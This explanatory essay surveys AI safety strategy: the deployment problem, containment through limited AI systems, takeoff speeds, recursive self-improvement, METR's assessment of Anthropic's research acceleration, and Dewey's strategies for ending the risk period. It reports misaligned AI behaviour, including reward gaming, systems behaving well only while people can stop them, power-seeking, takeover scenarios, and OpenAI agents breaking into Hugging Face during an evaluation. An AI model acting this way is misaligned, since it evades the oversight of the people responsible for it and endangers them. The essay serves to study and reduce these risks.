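# Using limited AI systems to prevent AI accidents and misuse during a fast or slow takeoff

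## Why one careful AI developer is not enough

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm, either because a system behaves in a way that nobody wanted or because somebody uses it to hurt others. Some proposals would address that danger partly with limited AI systems, which developers deliberately restrict in autonomy, generality, goals or access, even if the systems are very capable at some tasks. A limited system might look for security holes in software before criminals find them, or monitor a more powerful AI system for signs of sabotage. Using an AI system to prevent harm from other AI systems or their users is called protective use.

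Limited AI systems are needed to prevent accidents and misuse because there is more than one AI developer. A company that takes every precaution makes only its own systems safer. If a single badly made or badly used system could cause a catastrophe, the world's safety depends on the least careful developer able to build one.

### Agents, alignment, accidents and misuse

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines an agent in its glossary as a system that uses tools and interacts with its surroundings to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. It may create files, act on the web or hand parts of the job to other agents. Autonomy is a matter of degree. A chatbot that drafts an email for a person to check and send has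 very little autonomy, while an agent that spends a night repairing a large program, choosing each step itself, has a lot.

Agents in late 2026 can do long stretches of technical work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates them by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. By May 2026 the best result was about sixteen hours of software work, though the critic Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the system succeeds only half the time on tasks of that length. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Gains on work that a computer can check, such as coding, continued at an exponential rate, but judgment lagged. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's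 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Alignment is a system's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A misaligned system tends to use them in ways that conflict with these. Bengio and colleagues note that the relevant intentions may be those of the developer, the user or society as a whole, depending on the context.

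An AI system can become misaligned even if nobody deliberately gives it a bad goal. Developers train modern AI systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line. They may do this by rewarding good results, for instance, and the reward may be a poor measure of what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head, which kept it from seeing any dry tomatoes, and it stopped watering. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a sound reward. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

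Such behaviour is far from a catastrophe, and experts disagree about whether misalignment would lead to one. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that the tomato agent is misaligned only in the weak sense that its behaviour was unwanted, while the argument that AI systems would strip humanity of its power requires misalignment in a much stronger sense. That seems logically right, but it gives a developer little comfort, because the developer may be unable to tell which sort of system it has built. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on companies that turn over their own AI research to AI agents, these companies still have no clear method for training models that reliably pursue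 the intended goals, and they find it increasingly hard to tell a misaligned agent from an aligned one by testing.

An accident here means harm from an AI system that neither its developer nor its user intended, including harm from an AI pursuing its own goals. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had wanted them to attack another company. METR has since published an independent investigation of how the agents behaved and worked together.

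Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of AI. Computer break-ins can be misuse too. Bengio and colleagues report that malicious actors, including groups associated with states, use AI tools to assist their cyberattacks. The victim may suffer the same damage as in an accident, but the remedy is different. An AI system that helps a criminal break into a network is doing what its user intended, so training it to follow its user's intentions more faithfully would make matters worse. Misuse would therefore remain a problem even if AI accidents were completely prevented.

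### The deployment problem

Suppose a company believes it is close to building an extraordinarily powerful AI system but isn't sure the system is safe. In *Racing through a minefield*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), a cofounder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, asked what such a company should do. He called this the deployment problem, to distinguish it from the technical problem of alignment. A companion piece, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, defines it as the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI while uncertain about both how safe it will be and how close others are to deploying their own.

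If a careful AI developer rushes, it may cause a global catastrophe itself, but if it waits, a less careful developer may deploy a dangerous system first. Even if it builds a system that is both powerful and safe, other developers are still building theirs, and its success does not make those systems safe. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield, where every runner wants to be ahead and one mine could kill them all.

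The argument has three premises. First, AI able to automate effectively everything people do to advance science and technology could arrive this century. Second, such systems may well end up with dangerous aims unless developers make a considerable extra effort to prevent it. Third, the danger may be hard to see, because training a system to stop behaving badly might instead teach it to behave well only while people are able to stop it. Karnofsky compares this third difficulty to King Lear's problem, which is that it is hard to know how people will treat you once they have power over you if you have only seen how they behave without it.

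Because of the third premise, he doesn't expect ordinary commercial caution to be enough. A company has good business reasons to train out behaviour that customers would notice, but making a system safe enough to sell could take far less work, and a different kind of work, than making it robustly safe.

Making alignment easy would help less than one might hope. Karnofsky imagines that building a safe system takes a developer only about 10% more effort than building an equally powerful dangerous one. He still finds the situation nerve-racking, because many developers might try to build such systems and any one of them might skip the extra work. Reducing that work is very valuable because it makes each developer more likely to do it, but with enough developers, even a small chance that each will refuse becomes a large chance that at least one will.

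The companion analysis divides events into three phases, using an imaginary leading company called Magma. In the first, Magma is close to powerful AI but cannot yet trust it, so it works mainly on alignment and on securing its own systems. The second begins when Magma has AI that is both powerful and reliably aligned, but this success does not remove the threat that less cautious developers will deploy something dangerous. The third begins once that threat has become very small, and the main remaining risks come from people misusing systems that work as their users intend.

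### Containment

Karnofsky divides developers and governments into the cautious, who take the risk of misalignment very seriously, and the incautious, who don't. He says that for the world to get through the second phase, the cautious actors together must always have the power to contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe.

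The two halves of that condition have different requirements. To prevent deployment, someone has to find a dangerous project and have the authority or force to halt it. Limiting the damage doesn't require finding the project if computer networks, public health systems and other possible targets are defended well enough. This second approach also tolerates some failures, which matters because the condition has to hold continuously.

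Karnofsky thinks cautious actors will probably need capable AI of their own to meet the condition. If they stopped developing AI, incautious actors would likely have the most powerful systems, and people would have to contain those systems without comparable tools. If safe AI were widely used, it would already have patched many of the security holes that a dangerous system of similar power might exploit. The dangerous system would also have to compete with safe ones for money and allies.

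His essay lists six kinds of useful action: alignment research, threat assessment (measuring and demonstrating the danger), avoiding races, selective information sharing, global monitoring for dangerous projects, and defensive deployment (releasing AI systems once they are safe, to help guard against unsafe ones). He expects that AI systems could help with all six.

In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky drew hope for the cautious side from the historical record, in which the side with 90% of the resources usually wins. That is a fair expectation where strength adds up, as in economic competition, but it is less reliable where a small attacker can do disproportionate damage. A defender with nine times an attacker's resources might still lose a great many people to a single engineered disease.

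### Whether other developers would slow down

If every developer were glad to slow down as long as the others did, an agreement could remove much of the danger and containment would matter less. Karnofsky's 2022 essay allowed for this possibility, describing two companies that would both love to be careful and race only because they fear each other. By 2025 he had rejected this as a description of the industry. He told 80,000 Hours that too many of those involved don't believe in the risks or are content to run them, and would be pleased if a careful competitor withdrew because they would be more likely to win. He expected that if everyone who shared his worries left AI development, progress would slow only slightly.

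He was by then working at the AI company Anthropic, of which his wife is a cofounder and president, so he had a large financial stake in the conclusion that careful people should keep building AI. Other work gives that conclusion some support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects on human-level general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It also argues that building such AI without regard for safety is faster and easier, which would give careless developers an advantage. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a two-player race where speed could trade off against safety. Falling behind drove players towards unsafe development. A laboratory game can't show how a company's board would act,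 but this one suggests that carelessness depends partly on a developer's position in the race, so some incautious developers might become cautious if the pressure eased.

Anthropic, a leading developer, has since built the argument into its rules. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* records a second justification, that the old rules discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached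 a dangerous threshold, since doing so could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause.

Critics saw a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the abandoned commitments included one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A deeper problem is that any developer can use this reasoning. Each can consider itself cautious and its rivals incautious, and if all of them do so, they all go ahead. Karnofsky warned in 2022 that a developer could easily persuade itself that its own systems were the safer ones. The deployment problem shows that stopping alone may not be enough, but it doesn't show that going ahead is safe. A developer that goes ahead in the name of containment should explain how its systems will achieve it.

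### What limited AI would have to do

Karnofsky suggested that cautious developers might mainly build limited AI systems, which lack the ambitious aims that make AI dangerous, and use them for tasks such as safety research, so that later, less limited systems would be safer too. This approach is attractive because developers would get help with containment without first having to trust a powerful agent to act freely.

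The restrictions might leave a system without enough ability for the job. A program can find and patch security holes without long-term goals or much access to the outside world. Tracking and interfering with every dangerous AI project on earth is a much larger task, and a system capable of it might need so much access and independence that it would hardly count as limited. Each protective use therefore has to be assessed separately to determine how much capability it requires and whether a system with that capability would itself be dangerous.

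The answer may also depend on how fast AI improves. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If it lasts for years, developers can test a protective system and correct its faults, and governments have time to pass laws based on what the system finds. If it is too short for institutions to respond in time, only protections that are already in place, or that can work without institutions acting first, could help.

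## What fast and slow takeoff mean, and how fast progress is now

People who argue about takeoff speed often measure different things. The best-known writers on the subject disagree about when a takeoff starts, when it ends and what to measure, so one may call a takeoff slow while another calls the same takeoff fast.

### Measures of takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured a takeoff from when a machine reaches roughly human-level general ability to when it far exceeds that level. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He was interested in duration because it determines how much people can still do once the takeoff has begun.

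In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that avoids having to judge what counts as human-level. Takeoff is slow if world economic output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year. World output has been growing at around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four takes growth of about 19% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an upheaval. Output is also a late signal, because a company that kept its best systems for its own research could go through most of a takeoff before the economic statistics changed.

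In his 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how long it will take to get from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. His central estimate was about three years, with AI that greatly surpasses people arriving within another year, according to a summary on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. AI "can do" a job in this sense if it is clever enough for it, even if companies might still have to adapt it to the work or, for plumbing, give it a body.

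Davidson's forecast is moderate on Bostrom's scale, because Bostrom would count only the last part, from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, which Davidson put at 1 to 12 months. The same forecast might count as fast by Christiano's test, since three years leaves little room for a four-year doubling.

For the purpose of preventing harm, a takeoff is fast if it ends before institutions can respond, and slow if they have time to respond, which usually means years. The line between the two falls somewhere inside Bostrom's moderate category, and exactly where depends on the institution. A company can rewrite its security rules in a month, but a treaty usually takes years.

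### Speed and continuity

People debating takeoff also confuse speed with smoothness. Alexander compares takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but continuous, since any point is about as high as the point a millimetre away. AI could likewise improve without any sudden jump and still go from useful assistant to superhuman in a year.

The case for a jump comes largely from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long expected a sudden and catastrophic transition. Somebody might discover a new kind of AI that works far better than current methods, which would make forecasts based on steady growth in computing power irrelevant. The favourite precedent is human evolution. Lemurs, chimpanzees and *Homo erectus* all seem broadly similar, yet the species that followed travelled to the moon. Davidson's model mostly assumes that no such jump will happen,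 so we can't use it to estimate how likely one is.

A gradual takeoff doesn't necessarily come later than a sudden one. If weaker AI systems speed up research along the way, the world reaches any given level of ability sooner than it would if nothing changed until one major discovery. Alexander sees this as a reason to drop the word "slow" and forecast durations instead.

If progress is continuous, this year's AI systems resemble next year's, so developers can practise monitoring and defence on AI that is not yet very dangerous. How much practice they get depends on how fast progress is, and they would get very little in a smooth takeoff that lasted six months.

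### AI that improves AI

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. In the strong form of this loop, called recursive self-improvement, an AI designs and develops its own successor without human involvement.

The loop could be powerful because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Alexander reproduces a rough calculation in which a company trains an AI that matches human researchers, then uses a tenth of the training hardware to run 100 million copies of it. Doubling the efficiency of AI software might by then take 4 million researcher-years, a hundred times today's figure, but the copies could do it in about a month.

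Whether the loop then speeds up or dies down depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. A simple model shows where the dividing line is. Let *A* be the level of a company's software, meaning how much AI work it gets from fixed hardware, and let *R* be all the research done so far. Suppose that

*A* = *R*^*r*

where *r* measures the returns to research. Once AI systems do all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so *R* grows at a rate proportional to *A*.

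To double *A*, the company has to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before, but the workforce doing it is twice as large, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes 0.89 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much and takes 1.35 times as long. If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling takes as long as the last.

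Small differences in *r* add up quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes a month:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | about 4½ years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | just over 6 months |

If *r* stayed at 1.2, the doublings would shorten so fast that an infinite number of them would fit into about nine months. That can't happen, so *r* must fall as software approaches whatever limits exist. The model can't be used to predict where the process stops.

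Davidson made the same point with whole numbers in a September 2023 talk at Anthropic. In his example, one AI researcher spends three months writing the three papers needed to double its efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two researchers finish in two months, so progress accelerates even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows. Diminishing returns therefore prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough that each doubling takes more than twice the effort of the last.

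Davidson's evidence came from the research group Epoch AI, which had studied software that recognises photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. Epoch found that a second doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the first, which puts *r* just above the threshold of 1. Davidson warned that the data were very noisy and that image recognition may not resemble general AI. A later paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top, 0.6 times as long. Nobody has measured *r* well enough to say whether the loop would speed up or slow down.

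The model also leaves out everything that research needs besides researchers. Davidson considered the need for experiments the strongest objection to very rapid progress, because AI development is an experimental science and some experiments tie up large numbers of chips for weeks or months. If a company gained a million brilliant AI researchers but no additional chips, most of those researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

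Davidson's 2023 report used an economic formula for how far one input to production can replace another. A parameter called ρ (rho) sets the severity of the bottleneck, and Davidson used −0.5, the value he thought typical of the most similar economic cases. With that value and equal weights on thinking and computing, even unlimited thinking raises research output at most fourfold while computing power stays fixed. His simulations usually produced an explosion anyway, partly because investment and AI-designed hardware kept adding computing power, but a more conservative set of assumptions did not produce one.

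Retraining is a smaller obstacle. New ideas often require a company to retrain its system from scratch, which can take months, but Davidson pointed out that a company with large improvements could give up some of the gain to train faster. If three months of training would give a 10,000-fold gain, one month would give a gain of about 3,300-fold. Many improvements, such as better prompts or tools, need no retraining.

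He thought a tenfold speed-up in software progress was a real possibility. At that pace, one year would bring almost as large a gain as the one from GPT-2, which wrote shaky paragraphs in 2019, to GPT-4, which passed professional exams in 2023. Progress could reach that pace temporarily even if diminishing returns later slowed it. Some economists he spoke to were more sceptical, and the extreme version of their view was that no amount of AI labour could speed up AI progress more than two or three times.

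### What METR found at Anthropic

In 2026 METR, an outside group, got its first detailed look at the loop inside a leading company. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment.

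The public part of the case rests on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published earlier because METR included newer, unreleased models.

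Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is true, some of the apparent acceleration is a measurement error.

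METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. A hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started it, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that neither could account for how long it has lasted.

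People still run the research, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, though there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave those answers very little weight, because employees had put little effort into them and individual productivity is different from the company's rate of progress. If the answers were even roughly right, they would suggest severe bottlenecks, since a twelvefold gain in individual productivity would be producing only a twofold gain in progress.

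The 1.9 figure could overstate or understate the pace of progress. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most, so it may exaggerate the gain in general ability. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is. But further automation could make progress faster still. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this and had changed its mind several times as it got more information.

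Outsiders can check only part of the argument. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a cofounder who leads much of the company's safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap. That reason is plausible, but it also suits the company commercially. The public evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that progress has sped up than for the claim that AI is the main cause, which readers have to take largely on METR's word.

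Anthropic has since partly agreed. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. On 9 November, the company said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet this threshold. The next day, it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. The company may still have been late to notice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed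 the company's early warning threshold.

None of this settles the value of *r*, because the model above assumes that AI does all the research. While a company is still handing work over to AI, it gains labour, and its progress can speed up for a while even if *r* is 0.7. The speed of progress will test the value of *r* only once there is little work left to hand over. METR's estimate does count against the view that AI can never speed up progress more than two or three times, since it implies that the pace has already roughly doubled while AI is mostly an assistant.

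### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions within days of METR's report. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group calculates that AI now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down much. At that point, roughly, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its AI with a team of the world's best researchers. The forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

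Together, those forecasts describe a takeoff lasting months. That would be moderate by Bostrom's definition but fast for institutions, since few laws go from draft to enforcement within months.

The group got July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at judging which experiments are worth running. Extending a graph of how much of its research Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The group also ran its full simulation and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Half of those runs reached a superhuman researcher by February 2027.

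The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic, and a flaw in that data would shift several of the dates together. The February date deserves particularly little weight. Less than three months earlier, in even the most aggressive version of the simulation, a speed-up of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. Keeping only the matching runs therefore means relying on a small, unusual part of a model that had just been badly wrong, for reasons the forecasters have not worked out.

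The AI Futures Project has also changed its forecasts before. In its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. By the end of 2025, progress was slower than in the scenario, and the group's new model put superintelligence at 2034, as The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the expected date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes. The group deserves credit for revising its forecasts in public, but swings of several years in both directions show how much these dates depend on the latest evidence.

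Mowshowitz, who is himself worried about AI, thinks the group has gone somewhat too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. But he reports that Christiano, who proposed the test based on world output, has shifted to expecting very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

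The forecasts also depend on nobody slowing down. Anthropic has moved the start of its next big training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work. A critic objects in the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* that no outsider saw the original schedule or can confirm the new one. Even if the delay is real, it is short compared with the gap of more than a year between the group's earliest and latest dates.

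### The case for slow adoption

The best-known argument against expecting such abrupt change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the much slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. In their view, methods may advance quickly, but the effects on the world will arrive only as fast as the slowest stage allows, which could mean decades.

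Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric one. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where the danger of mistakes gives organisations good reason to be careful. They also distrust headlines about rapid uptake. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so seldom that it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

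Spending on AI has since grown faster than that picture would suggest. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and that early in 2026 it was growing at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year. But that rate may not last for a year, and a company can spend heavily on AI without reorganising its work, the step that took factories so long. World output also shows no sign of a four-year doubling. Narayanan and Kapoor's position on the economy as a whole still fits the evidence in 2026, though less well than it did before.

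Their argument is much weaker as a reason to expect a slow takeoff. An AI company can use its products in its own research without waiting for hospitals or insurers to adopt them. It knows the products better than anyone and can often check the results automatically. The obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe are about as low in that research as anywhere, and METR found the pace doubling there.

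They reply that skill at tasks with checkable answers probably doesn't turn easily into the ability to run a business or fight a war, because much of the necessary knowledge comes only from slow contact with the real world. METR's caveat about its index is consistent with this view, as is AI's lagging judgment on open-ended work. If they are right, software could improve explosively for some time without producing AI that is far better than people at everything.

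Slow adoption could also delay protection. A hospital that takes years to approve an AI system for reading scans may take nearly as long to approve one that protects its network. Attackers don't need approval, so rapid progress in AI labs combined with slow adoption elsewhere could leave the public more exposed than either would alone.

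## The risk period and the ways to end it

The world has to restrain careless AI developers year after year, because new projects keep starting. *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey, 2015) asks what could end this danger.

He supposes that, from some point on, every AI project carries some risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, because its system might undergo a fast takeoff. Humanity's chances of survival would then decay exponentially until new projects no longer carried this risk. The risk period is the time during which any new AI project might cause a global catastrophe.

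*What could we do about intelligence explosion* (Dewey, 2014) describes how one project could cause damage across the world. A system improves itself repeatedly until it is extremely good at planning, and then somebody accidentally misuses it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so the system seeks both, and the side effects spread worldwide. Dewey thought such an accident becomes likely over many uses, even though any single use might go well.

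Not everyone accepts the supposition. In *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the editorial to the book that contains Dewey's chapter, Müller (2016) notes that Bishop, who wrote the next chapter, sees no good reason to worry about existential risk from AI. Bishop argues that machines will never be intelligent enough because they will lack consciousness, understanding and insight. If he is right, the risk period will never begin. But a machine that was good enough at planning could do the damage Dewey described even if it had no inner experience.

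### How survival decays

In the simplest version of the model, each project carries the same risk *p*, and one project's result has no bearing on another's. The chance of surviving *n* projects is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the risk per project, *p*, is 1%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving 10 projects but only a 37% chance of surviving 100. Halving *p* raises the chance of surviving 100 projects to 61%, but it falls back to 37% after 200. To keep a 90% chance of surviving 100 projects, developers would have to reduce *p* to about 0.1%, and even that would not maintain a 90% chance over the next thousand.

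Making individual projects safer therefore delays the decay without stopping it. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) makes a related distinction between local solutions, which make one AI system safe, and global solutions, which ensure that no AI system on Earth is dangerous. According to the paper, a local solution can become global only if something spreads it, such as an international agreement, or if the first AI built that way becomes the only global power.

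### What a strategy has to withstand

Dewey argued that any strategy for ending the risk period should keep working when governments get involved, whether by nationalising, regulating or restricting AI projects. A plan built around one trusted company fails if the government takes the company over, or bans the work at home while a foreign competitor continues it. But governments can also help, since they will have their own reasons to reduce the risk and powers that companies lack.

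A strategy also has to allow for the extra difficulty of the control problem, which is how to keep a powerful AI system from doing things its makers don't want. A developer that skips this work can finish sooner, so any plan for a careful developer to finish first has to make up the lost time.

Dewey's remaining requirement concerns projects that are unable or unwilling to invest in robust control. A few of these can account for nearly all the danger. If nine careful projects each carry a 0.1% risk and one careless project carries a 20% risk, the chance of surviving all ten is 79%. Making the nine careful projects perfectly safe would raise it only to 80%, while reducing the careless project's risk to 1% would raise it to 98%. Better safety methods help most if they reach the developers least interested in them, but a strategy can't assume that they will.

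### Four classes of strategy

Dewey found four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the risk period: international coordination, a sovereign AI, an AI-empowered project, and some other decisive technological advantage.

Government involvement is much less of a threat to international coordination, which relies on governments. Governments could also impose safety measures on projects that would never adopt them voluntarily. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA* (June 2015), Nate Soares, who had just taken over the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named policy work and international coordination as the most neglected part of reducing existential risk. He thought an international arms race would make it much harder to ensure that somebody builds an aligned AI. Turchin and colleagues are pessimistic about a worldwide ban. They think an agency able to enforce one would amount to a world government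 for containing AI, and that countries might agree to create it only after a spectacular accident. Under Dewey's model, waiting for such an accident is dangerous because the first one might itself be the catastrophe.

A sovereign AI acts in the world on its own judgement. It could respond faster than any government and might be able to stop every dangerous project. But its makers would have to get its goals right before starting it, because people might be unable to correct it afterwards. Turchin and colleagues also object that if one country builds an AI to shut down everybody else's projects, other countries may see that as an act of war, and the prospect might provoke them to attack first.

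In an AI-empowered project, people use AI to gain the abilities they need to end the risk period, but they keep the decisions for themselves. Dewey's scheme uses limited AI mainly here, because such a project needs powerful tools but not a machine that can be trusted to rule. Turchin and colleagues report that Dewey thought an AI that does not improve itself could provide the necessary advantage. They also cite a similar argument by Kaj Sotala, that an AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others) just by being good enough at designing weapons or at military and political planning.

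Leaving out self-improvement removes one source of danger, but it doesn't make the project safe for everyone else. An AI that reliably designs weapons for its owner is under control, but the owner may misuse those weapons. Government involvement is a particular difficulty because a government that seized the project would also gain its lead.

The last class covers decisive advantages from technology other than AI. Turchin and colleagues mention weapons based on nanotechnology, which builds things at the scale of molecules. Such an advantage could avoid the problem of controlling a powerful AI, but someone would have to obtain it before many dangerous AI projects had run. Limited AI might speed up the invention, and this class would then begin to overlap with the AI-empowered project. Limited AI could also help countries check that others are keeping an agreement, but in that case the agreement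 itself would end the risk period.

According to Turchin and colleagues, Dewey also distinguished proactive from reactive uses of the first powerful AI. A proactive AI prevents others from building AI, by force if necessary, which limits *n* in the formula. A reactive AI lets them continue and only limits their takeoffs or makes them safe, which lowers *p*. If a reactive defence stopped 99 of every 100 catastrophes, a risk of 1% per project would fall to 0.01%, and the chance of surviving 100 projects would rise from 37% to 99%. The chance of survival would fall to 37% only after about 10,000 projects. Such a defence would give people a long time to find something better, though it would not strictly end the risk period.

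### Unequal, related and changing risks

The formula assumes that projects are independent, which may make the outlook seem worse than it is. Developers use similar methods, so their projects may well be safe or dangerous together. Suppose there is an even chance that the standard method is completely safe and an even chance that it carries a 2% risk of catastrophe per project. The average risk is still 1%, but the chance of surviving 100 projects is 57% instead of 37%, and it never falls below 50%, however many projects there are. Shared methods don't make the first project any safer, and they improve the odds over many projects only because one catastrophe is as bad as several.

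Projects can also affect each other directly. A successful project may produce tools that protect against the next one, or it may frighten competitors into taking fewer precautions. The formula leaves out both effects.

The risk is also unlikely to stay constant. Developers can learn from failures that fall far short of catastrophe, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and make later systems safer. But later systems will be more capable, and as they become cheaper to build, more people will be able to afford one, including careless people. A fast takeoff would also leave developers less time to learn from failures.

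It also matters whether the danger grows with the number of projects or with time. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* explains the distinction, which Bostrom appears to have introduced. A state risk, such as that of an asteroid strike, grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The entry suggests that AI may be the clearest example of a step risk.

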